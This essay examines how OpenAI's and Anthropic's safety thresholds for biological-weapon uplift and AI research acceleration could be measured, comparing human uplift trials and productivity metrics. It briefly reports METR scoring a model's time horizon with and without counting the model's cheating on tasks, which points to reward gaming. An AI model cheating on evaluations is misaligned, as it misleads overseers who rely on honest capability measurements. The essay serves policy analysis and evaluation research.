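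The amount of harm is also undefined. OpenAI's main framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, but its phrase "known biological or chemical threats" includes no figure. OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses the same phrase, but the risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic's policy deliberately uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than a statutory one, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. A weapon likely to kill 60 people would exceed the figure in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, fall far below the scale in OpenAI's main framework, and presumably not count as catastrophic under Anthropic's policy.

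Finally, OpenAI's threshold, read literally, can be met with either a biological or a chemical task. But OpenAI prioritizes biological tests, because biological threats are potentially more severe, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but not at biology might therefore cross the threshold as written, while an evaluator who relied on the biology results would conclude that it had not.

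### How to measure improvement

Suppose Model A raises novices' success rate on a hard task from 5 to 10 per cent, and Model B raises it on an easier task from 40 to 60 per cent. An evaluator can measure each model's uplift by dividing the new rate by the old rate, subtracting the old rate from the new rate, or calculating the odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so Model B raises them from 40/60 to 60/40, an odds ratio of 2.25.

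| | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 5 points | 2.1 |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | 2.25 |

Two evaluators could agree on every figure in the table and still reach opposite verdicts on both models. If one sets the limit at "at least double" and the other at "at least 10 points", the first will find that only Model A crosses the threshold and the second that only Model B does. Using odds ratios doesn't remove the ambiguity, because both models pass a limit of 2 but only Model B passes a limit of 2.2.

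The difference has the advantage of counting extra successes. If a thousand novices attempted each task, Model A would add 50 successes and Model B would add 200. OpenAI associates its High level with the danger of a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks, and extra successes are the closest of these measures to a frequency.

A trial usually covers only part of the work of making a weapon, and an evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about the whole may prefer the ratio. Suppose 99 in every 100 people fail at the rest of the work, and neither model helps with it. Model B would then raise the success rate for the whole project from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 0.2, but the ratio is still 1.5. The ratio works less well for easy tasks, because once more than half of the comparison group succeeds, no model can double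 the success rate.

If a model helps with every stage, the improvements multiply. Suppose that making a weapon takes five stages, that each is as difficult as Model B's task, and that success at one stage doesn't affect the chances at the next. A novice's probability of completing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1.0 per cent, without the model and 0.6⁵, or about 7.8 per cent, with it. The ratio is 7.6 and the difference is 6.8 points, so Model B passes the limit of "at least double" and fails the limit of "at least 10 points". This reverses its result on a single stage. In reality, someone who does well at one stage is likely to do well at the next, which would raise both probabilities.

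Uplift could also be measured by time saved, as well as by success rates. OpenAI defines the whole category as a model's ability to "accelerate and expand access to" biological and chemical research. A model that cut a year's work to a month for people who would have finished anyway would speed up the research without widening access to it. A trial of that model would show no uplift if it recorded only whether people had finished by the end of the year, but a great deal if it recorded their hours.

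The examples in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* suggest another measure, the quality of the information a model provides, including whether it resembles what someone would learn from talking to an expert. Specialists could grade this without a laboratory study. Models would probably pass such a test well before they raised novices' success in the laboratory, so under this reading they would cross the threshold earlier.

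### How long people may try

Neither company's wording sets a time limit or a number of attempts. One evaluator could defend allowing a single attempt, since a failure costs money and may attract the police. Another could defend allowing a year of repeated attempts, since a determined group would not give up after one failure.

If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Model A, the chance of success in one attempt is 5 per cent without the model and 10 per cent with it. Ten attempts raise those chances to 40 and 65 per cent, which looks much more like Model B, and fifty raise them to 92 and 99 per cent.

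The same model therefore crosses only the "at least double" threshold if people get one attempt, only the "at least 10 points" threshold if they get ten, and neither if they get fifty. More attempts steadily reduce the ratio between the two groups' success rates, while the difference grows at first and then shrinks as success becomes nearly certain in both groups.

Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures or keep repeating the same mistake. A model that explains what went wrong would help little on a first attempt and more on later ones, so a short trial could understate its uplift, even when uplift is measured as a ratio.

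### How much is "meaningful"

Suppose both companies agreed on all of these choices. They would recruit biology graduates, give the comparison group the tools of 2021, specify one task, allow ten attempts and measure the difference in success rates. If the difference was 8 percentage points, in a trial large enough to make statistical uncertainty negligible, the companies could still disagree about whether 8 points is meaningful.

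Unlike the earlier choices, which concern the measurand, this disagreement concerns the limit. The courier's notice left the measurand unclear, because "contents" might or might not include padding. If the notice had banned "heavy" parcels instead, the clerk could have known the weight to the nearest gram and still not known whether to accept the parcel. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* defines definitional uncertainty as covering only the measurand, so uncertainty about the limit is a separate problem, although either one leaves the clerk unable to decide.

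"Meaningful" doesn't specify what kind of improvement counts (the measurand) or how large it has to be (the limit), and neither does Anthropic's "significantly". Biologists and statisticians can help define the measurand by investigating which measure best tracks the danger of an attack. Setting the limit means deciding how much extra danger is acceptable in return for a model's benefits, which scientific evidence can inform but can't settle.

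At the low end, a "meaningful" improvement could be any that is clearly greater than zero. Anthropic's word is easy to read this way, since statisticians call a result significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. In a trial with enough participants, a gain of a single percentage point would qualify. OpenAI's wording could be read more strictly, because it requires that the help "enables" novices to create a threat, which could mean that most of them succeed. Model B, with 60 per cent, would then have crossed the threshold, and Model A, with 10 per cent, would not. If "enables" means only that some people succeed who would otherwise have failed, both models have crossed it.

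The *Frontier Governance Framework* narrows this range a little. OpenAI places "minor uplift" in its lowest tier, so "meaningful" must be more than minor. That tier's examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, which is already considerable help. But they also include troubleshooting common failures, while the next tier's include information that makes for "accurate and successful troubleshooting". An evaluator would have trouble deciding which tier fits a model that is good at troubleshooting.

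The adverbs don't help in comparing the two companies either. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which introduced the October 2024 version, used "meaningfully assist" to describe the weapons threshold. Anthropic now writes "significantly help", and it is unclear from the wording which phrase is more demanding.

Some of this openness is deliberate. Anthropic wants developers to keep some flexibility in how they evaluate thresholds, but acknowledges that they may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

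A developer that applies its safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI has sometimes done, can adopt the most cautious reading without clarifying the wording. But to show that a model is safely below the threshold, a developer has to write down every defensible reading and show that the model is below the threshold on each one.

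## What uplift trials have measured

Researchers running a trial have to settle what a threshold's wording leaves open, so each trial measures one or more readings of "uplift to novices". Results so far range from a slight fall in success to a roughly fourfold gain.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half studied biological sciences, about a third studied other sciences or engineering, and the rest came from the humanities and elsewhere. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human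 guidance on five laboratory tasks modelled on virus production, with unlimited attempts.

The comparison group could search the web, read forums and watch videos, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. These conditions are close to OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, except that participants could read web pages from 2025. The other group had the best models available that summer from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

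The trial's preregistered main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut novices' chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. With two more completions, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

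Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that they had not planned in advance, pooling the results of all five tasks and allowing for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that AI helps at all.

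Completing a three-task sequence and succeeding at one typical task are different outcomes. The estimate for the first is about a fifth below 1, the value for no effect, and the estimate for the second is about two fifths above it. Someone could therefore cite the same trial to report that these novices did worse with AI or that they did better, although both intervals include 1.

Most of the gap between 0.79 and 1.42, though, comes from pooling. The pooled model's estimate for the original measurand, the three-task sequence, was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Evidence from the other tasks raised this estimate, which otherwise rests on nine people. The change in definition accounts only for the remaining rise, from 1.32 to 1.42.

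Pooling is reasonable if AI helps about equally across tasks. That may not hold here, since the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for one core task and made frequent errors on another. But the unpooled figure is also too imprecise to rely on.

The trial supports several other readings of uplift as well:

| What counts as uplift | With AI | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
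| Completing the core sequence (registered outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completing the core sequence, pooled model | | | ratio 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Succeeding at a typical task, pooled model | | | ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Succeeding at cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | ratio 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Succeeding at cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | ratio 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
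| Time to succeed at cell culture | | | about six days sooner (P = 0.02) |
| Getting further through a task's steps | | | 81 to 96% probability that AI helps, depending on the task |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference, and 0.05 is the conventional cut-off for significance. The two cell culture rows fall on opposite sides of that cut-off. The first counts the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, so it measures the effect of offering AI to novices. The second excludes them, so it measures the effect among novices who persist. A determined attacker would presumably persist, which makes the second row more relevant to that case, but the first better fits a threshold about novices in general.

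The evidence that AI helped is most consistent when the threshold is read as being about steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These gains may matter even if the AI group didn't finish more often, because a person who gets further in eight weeks may finish in twelve. But they may not matter if the last steps are the ones that stop people.

After the trial ended, the team also changed what counted as success in the main outcome, "completing the sequence". They lowered the pass mark for one of the three core tasks to a fifth of its original level, because the materials supplied had made the original hard to reach. This made the sequence easier to complete, but the change is unlikely to have been meant to favour either group, since the people analysing the data did not yet know who had used AI.

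Hong and colleagues don't name a level of uplift that would be dangerous. They note that experts have not agreed on what counts as meaningful, and offer their estimates as a starting point. The conclusion depends on which limit is chosen, as the two earlier examples, "at least double" and "at least 10 points", show. For the core sequence, the difference between the groups is −1.4 percentage points, and a standard calculation from the counts (Newcombe's method) gives a 95 per cent interval of about −10 to +7 points. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a gain of 10 points, but it can't exclude a doubling. For cell culture, the observed gain of 13.5 points exceeds the 10-point limit, but a doubling is impossible because more than half the comparison group succeeded unaided.

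Within this one trial, statistical uncertainty is a bigger problem than definitional uncertainty. The ratios in the table run from 0.79 to 1.42 across readings, whereas the interval for the registered outcome alone runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The sequence turned out to be much harder than either group expected. At a base rate of 6.6 per cent, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, over three times as many as took part, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. Even a trial of that size would not settle which row of the table a threshold refers to.

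### The same generation of models, on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices with many of the same models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and got a very different result. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems that need only a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and some programming experience, did the coding and longer design tasks either with AI or without it. The comparison group again had the internet but no AI.

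They report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of success rates overstates the gain. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, about three and a half times as high and a gain of at least 12 percentage points. All three measures would exceed the example limits of doubling and 10 percentage points.

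The exception among the eight problem sets was a long virology design problem, on which participants without AI scored 58 per cent and those with it 53 per cent. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that the problem was built on, and they suspect that this removed the models' main advantage, finding the right literature. If they are right, the choice of baseline matters, because giving the comparison group one document eliminated an uplift that was large elsewhere. The evidence is only suggestive, since the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem and the models sometimes refused to help.

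On most of the problem sets, an AI model working alone beat the novices using one. These trials measure how a person and a model perform together. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to novices trusting the models too little. Hong and colleagues saw something similar in the laboratory, where 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Better-trained users might get more out of the same model, so a threshold defined by what a model "can" do for novices may require a different trial from one defined by what it does for them in practice.

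### Where the limits came from

OpenAI faced the lack of a defined limit from the start. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course answered written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Specialists marked the answers on a ten-point scale without knowing who had used the model.

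GPT-4 raised the average accuracy mark by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made, although a single test on total accuracy would have given a significant result. The study can't show whether the experts gained more because they knew more biology or because they used a version of GPT-4 that never refused. The students used the public version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

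To judge whether the gains mattered, OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, which it treated as the level of concern. In principle, only a 10 meant that the answer would work, but the team thought scores near 10 were worrying too. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every question, but again the differences were not statistically significant. On most questions almost nobody scored 9 or 10, so the team could learn very little from comparing the groups at those levels.

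A mark of 8 is a threshold for one person's answer, and it doesn't settle how many more people have to reach it before the model is dangerous. OpenAI wrote that it was "not yet clear what level of increased information access would actually be dangerous", and it expected that level to change as laboratory services became easier to buy. It had adopted its Preparedness Framework weeks earlier, so it had committed to acting on a level of risk that it didn't yet know how to recognise.

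Outsiders drew broader conclusions from such results than the measurements supported. Walsh (2024) compared OpenAI's study with one by the research organisation RAND, in which small groups rather than individuals planned an attack. RAND had concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement because RAND had looked only at whether people could produce a plan. Walsh had the same concern about OpenAI's finding of "at most a mild uplift".

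By May 2025 Anthropic was using numerical limits. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's red team wrote elsewhere that the company chose basic internet resources as "the most easily accessible alternative". The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

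The comparison group averaged 25 per cent of the marks, the Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the comparison group's and reported uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It considered uplift of up to 2.8 times to be acceptable and uplift of five times or more to create significant additional risk.

Anthropic justified the two limits with a "threat analysis", but its account of the trial doesn't include a derivation. One may exist, since Anthropic shares some of its evaluation thresholds only with outside testers. It did disclose that it estimates real-world uplift with a probabilistic model, and that it was unsure how uplift in a test carries over to the real world. The limits seem to have originally applied to real-world uplift. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are a much weaker proxy,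 but applied similar numbers to them "to be conservative".

Treating a ratio of marks as a ratio of success rates is conservative if AI improves people's plans more than it improves their chances of carrying them out. But the two ratios measure different things, and a limit worked out for one has no particular meaning for the other. If uplift means higher marks, Opus 4 raised them by a factor of 2.5 in the trial. But every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error. No group produced a plan that would work, so uplift can't be calculated as a ratio of working plans.

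No model could have reached the upper limit of five times uplift. The comparison group scored 25 per cent, and five times that is 125 per cent, as *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out. The highest possible uplift was four times. A reply there, apparently from someone at Anthropic, concedes that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic also gave an alternative, "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define it. The group with the model would have to score 105 per cent if raw uplift means the difference between the groups' scores, but only 80 per cent if it means that group's score alone.

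It is also unclear whether Opus 4 falls above or below the lower limit of 2.8. Anthropic gave the scores as 25 ± 13 and 63 ± 13 per cent without stating what the ± stands for. If it is the standard deviation among about nine people per group, the ratio of 2.53 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If it is already a 95 per cent margin on each average, the interval is about 1.4 to 4.4. Because both intervals contain 2.8, Anthropic's conclusion that it could not rule out the threshold for Opus 4 was a sensible reading of a small trial, even though 2.53 was within its acceptable range. The conclusion also means that a ratio below 2.8 was not enough to rule out the threshold.

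These limits aren't directly comparable with the laboratory trial's results, even though the trial's interval for a typical task ends at 2.62, just under 2.8. The trial measured success at single tasks with the materials provided, and Hong and colleagues warn against extending its results to a complete project or to the worst case. Multiplying the single-task figures together doesn't work either. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give 2.9 if the gains were independent, but the same model's estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32.

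### Trials of newer models

Few developers have published human trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) surveyed seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with one, presumably leaving out OpenAI's GPT-4 study because of its age.

Anthropic has continued to run trials, but with different participants. In June 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 to five teams of three, each with a biologist with a doctorate, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models, and asked them to develop a catastrophic biological scenario. In a second trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three with the internet alone. These participants had far more expertise than people with the "basic technical backgrounds" described in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. The trials are better suited to its other threshold, for novel weapons,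 which depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts.

The biology teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but all of their plans proved to have critical gaps when examined. Self-reported uplift is a weak measure. In the laboratory trial, people with AI came to think it less helpful over the weeks, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Neither opinion corresponded to a clear difference in success, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. For the chemists, Anthropic did have a comparison group and found significant uplift over it, but that group had only three people.

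In a third exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

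This is suggestive at best. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two of six places by chance one time in five, so the ranking fits Anthropic's interpretation. But every team used the model, so the exercise doesn't measure how large the specialists' lead would have been on this problem without it. The baseline of 40 to 95 days is an estimate by people who had seen the finished plans. The exercise also measured time saved by experts, which is not "uplift to novices" under any reading of that phrase.

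Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the novice threshold, while writing that this was "difficult to say with full confidence". It relied on expert testing, automated tests and the record of earlier models, and would have needed compelling evidence to decide otherwise. Anthropic judged, again with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. Neither judgment is a measured ratio that can be compared with 2.8.

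The laboratory trial can't fill this gap because it tested models from mid-2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. Anthropic has complained that such studies finish after stronger models have arrived, and was probably referring to this trial. An industry body that Anthropic belongs to helped fund the trial.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | People | Comparison group | Outcome | Result | Stated limit |
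|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet | Marks out of 10 for written answers | +0.88 experts, +0.25 students, not significant | 8 out of 10 for an answer, none for uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Basic internet | Marks for a written plan | 2.53 times (Opus 4), 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) | Up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more concerning |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet without AI | Completing laboratory tasks | ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | None given |
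| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet without AI | Correct answers on a computer | odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | None given |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 biology trial | 5 expert teams | None reported | Graded scenarios | "moderate-to-high" uplift, as reported by the teams | No number given |

The most informative comparison is between the two 2025 trials of novices, because their models and baselines were so similar. With a 5 per cent success rate in the comparison group, the odds ratio of 4.16 converts to a ratio of success rates of about 3.6, with an interval of about 2.4 to 5.3. The laboratory estimate for a typical task was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The intervals barely overlap, and sampling error alone would seldom produce a gap that wide. Differences between the models can't explain much of the gap either, since both groups of novices had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and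 Claude Opus 4 for at least part of the study.

The remaining possible explanation is a difference in what the researchers measured, most obviously between answering questions and doing hands-on work. Hong and colleagues partly favour this explanation. They suggest that written tests miss the practical skills that people learn better from a demonstration. Anthropic uses a similar rule of thumb, that AI does worse in real settings than on tasks with a clear score, so it gives less weight to impressive test results.

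But the trials also differed in other ways, any of which could account for part of the gap. Participants in the laboratory had up to 156 hours and could retry until they succeeded, while those at a computer had at most 13 hours. Many in the computer group could program, and some had worked on testing language models. The comparison rate for a single task was as high as 55 per cent in the laboratory group, which leaves little room for a large ratio, and about 5 per cent in the computer group. The published data don't separate the effects of these differences, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how their result would carry over to a laboratory.

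Anthropic's planning trial is the best evidence on what the models contribute, because it tested several models on one task with one rubric. Opus 4's 21-point lead over Sonnet 4 is probably real, though chance could explain it if the ± in the scores is the standard error of each average. Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of Sonnet 4, showed an uplift of 1.53 times on the updated rubric, and Sonnet 4's lead over it is too small to establish with groups of this size. Anthropic also tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the one it released.

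Results from different years are much harder to compare. The gain in written work rose from less than one point out of 10 with GPT-4 in 2024 to 38 points out of 100 with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The models had improved, but the task had also grown from separate questions answered in about three hours to a full plan written over two days, and the model in the earlier study had refused students' requests. The participants were contractors in the Opus 4 trial and people with doctorates in the Mythos 5 trial, and Anthropic found that its model gave more uplift to users who already knew more. A rise in uplift between those two trials could therefore come from the model, the users or both.

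GPT-5 came out while the laboratory study was running, and everyone in the AI group got access on the same day, after six weeks of practice, so the study can't distinguish the effect of the new model from the effect of practice. Separating the two would require a trial that randomly assigned similar novices to an older or a newer model, on the same tasks and over the same weeks.

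## Thresholds for the acceleration of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research contains a number, unlike its weapons thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that a model would reach the threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". An evaluator therefore knows that "significant" acceleration means a factor of two, but she still has to know what should be doubling. By July, Anthropic conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

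Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. The company thinks this could make threats in other fields, such as weapons development, arrive very quickly.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The working test in the February version concerned only acceleration.

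### Doubling progress or doubling productivity

Readers of the February policy noticed that the new sentence could mean either that AI doubles the pace at which AI systems improve or that it doubles the productivity of the researchers who improve them. Anthropic explained in version 3.1, in April, that it meant the pace of improvement in "aggregate AI capabilities".

The two readings differ because progress also depends on inputs other than researchers' work, such as computing power. A team with twice as many ideas gains little if it has no spare chips to test them on.

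Anthropic illustrates its reading with an example in which the computing power a developer uses for training and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple in a normal year. "Effective scale", which combines the two, then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold increase in one year. A reader who doubled the yearly factor instead would set the limit at 18, which is only about 1.3 times the normal rate (ln 18 / ln 9) because the growth compounds.

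The two readings differ widely on the same figures. Suppose that AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, while computing power still triples each year. If doubling researchers' productivity made algorithms improve twice as fast, algorithmic efficiency would grow 9-fold in a year and effective scale 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the normal rate. For effective scale to grow 81-fold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which normally takes three years. Even this calculation probably overstates the effect of doubled productivity, since Anthropic points out that doubling inputs doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

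Anthropic wrote on its website that the April change did not significantly alter the substance of the policy, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" that better reflected its original intent. Both descriptions may be fair if Anthropic had always meant aggregate progress, but the threshold changed considerably for outsiders who had read the sentence as being about productivity.

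### What the doubling leaves open

Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic can reach the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress. The doubling must also be plausibly "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

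To apply the acceleration route, an evaluator needs an index of capability, and the policy doesn't name one. The scale of the index matters as much as its contents. Suppose the best model can complete one-hour tasks, its successor a year later can complete two-hour tasks, and the next year's model can complete four-hour tasks. Progress is steady if the evaluator counts doublings, but if they count hours, the yearly gain has doubled from one hour to two and will double again every year if the trend continues. Anthropic's example of 9 and 81 suggests counting in multiples, but it concerns effective scale, and an index made from test scores has no equally natural unit.

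Scoring rules can change the result too. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and at over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. That gap is wider than the statistical interval under METR's standard rule.

The choice of how to count cheating would also affect an evaluator's measure of acceleration if it were based on time horizons. Suppose that a model released a year earlier had never cheated and had a time horizon of 1.4 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is three doublings longer if cheating counts as failure and about 7.6 doublings longer if it counts as success. An evaluator who took three doublings a year as the normal rate would report no acceleration under the first rule. Under the second, the evaluator would report that the rate had more than doubled, to about two and a half times normal.

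The evaluator also needs a rate to compare with, and Anthropic requires two. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models. The company has a record of past progress, but it can only estimate how fast its researchers would progress now without AI.

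In July, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in progress from other causes. Suppose its models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and would now gain only 5 without AI's help, but still gain 10 with it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic's reason was that the slowdown might keep offsetting AI's help, in which case progress would continue at the same pace.

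That forecast is reasonable, but it depends on the slowdown continuing. If AI doubles the pace the field would have without it, and that underlying pace recovers to 10 points a year, progress will jump to 20. A developer that waited for the jump would be warned late. The opposite case also fails to cross the threshold. If more staff and chips would have raised progress to 15 points without AI, and the observed rate is 20, progress has doubled from its past rate but is only a third faster than it would have been without AI.

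"Substantially attributable" leaves unclear how much of the doubling AI has to cause. Half would be a natural reading, but so would a quarter if no other factor contributed more. Anthropic also requires only that this attribution be plausible, which lowers the standard of proof by an unstated amount. A cautious evaluator might treat the condition as met unless she could rule it out, while a sceptical one might want evidence that automation was the most likely cause.

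### Three measures of productivity

The reading Anthropic rejected would have been no easier to apply, because "twice as productive" also has several meanings. In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures of how much AI raises a person's productivity. They differ because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster.

METR's first example is a software engineer with an eight-hour day. Before AI, she completes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

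METR measures the gain on her old tasks by asking how long her original day's work would take with AI. Four documents and four pull requests now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 per cent. It measures the gain on her new tasks by asking how long her current day's work would have taken without AI. Four documents and eight pull requests would have taken twelve hours instead of eight, a gain of 50 per cent.

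The remaining measure is the value of her output, which depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for the other. METR assumes this value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of about 41 per cent.

In a second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the three gains spread out:

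| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Value produced | +41% | +124% |
| Time saved on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

Twice as productive means a gain of 100 per cent. In the second example, the engineer passes that threshold on value and on new tasks but not on old tasks. She could never pass it there, because she spent half of her original day on documents, which AI doesn't speed up. Even if pull requests took no time, the original eight hours of work would still take four.

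The value measure always falls between the other two if people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. METR acknowledges that people may misjudge how much AI helps, which could reverse the order. It also warns about "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. These tasks make the gain on new tasks look enormous but add little value.

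METR applied the distinction to a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that the Claude chatbot raises overall productivity by about 17 per cent. People regularly used Claude for tasks that made up about 11 per cent of work, weighted by wages, and it appeared to make those tasks five times as fast, so Tamkin and McCrory multiplied that share by ln 5. The share describes work before AI, so the estimate should be too low. METR still thinks it is probably too high, because people use Claude for the particular jobs where it saves most time, and other jobs in the same category may not speed up fivefold.

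Anthropic's staff provide a more extreme case. METR studied the company's internal research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered these answers, which came from informal Slack polls, very weak evidence.

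The staff were probably thinking of the work they do now, which gives the highest figure of the three measures. In METR's example, if AI made pull requests 23 times as fast, the engineer would be 12 times as productive on new tasks. Her work would be about 4.8 times as valuable, and she would be 1.9 times as productive on old tasks, which is short of doubling. Nobody has published how Anthropic's researchers divide their time, so their figures could be quite different.

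### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI uses something close to the productivity reading for one threshold and the progress reading for the other. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it has the same effect as supplying every researcher at the company with "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the same researchers in 2024.

This wording gives no number, and an evaluator could derive several from it. If an assistant counts as one extra worker, the threshold is roughly a doubling of labour. But an assistant needs instructions and someone has to check the work, so output may grow much less. It may also grow more, if the assistant takes over routine programming and frees the researcher for work that only she can do. METR's three measures would give three different answers even for a human assistant. "Every" is also unclear,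 since a model might transform the work of researchers who write code all day and hardly help those who plan experiments.

The 2024 baseline is more precise than most, but it already includes some AI. OpenAI's researchers had chatbots in 2024, so the help those tools gave them doesn't count towards the threshold. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, as its baseline, so it counts all the help that chatbots give.

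The Critical level is "fully automated AI R&D". OpenAI gives two signs of it, either of which is enough. One is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is a model that causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and keeps this up for several months.

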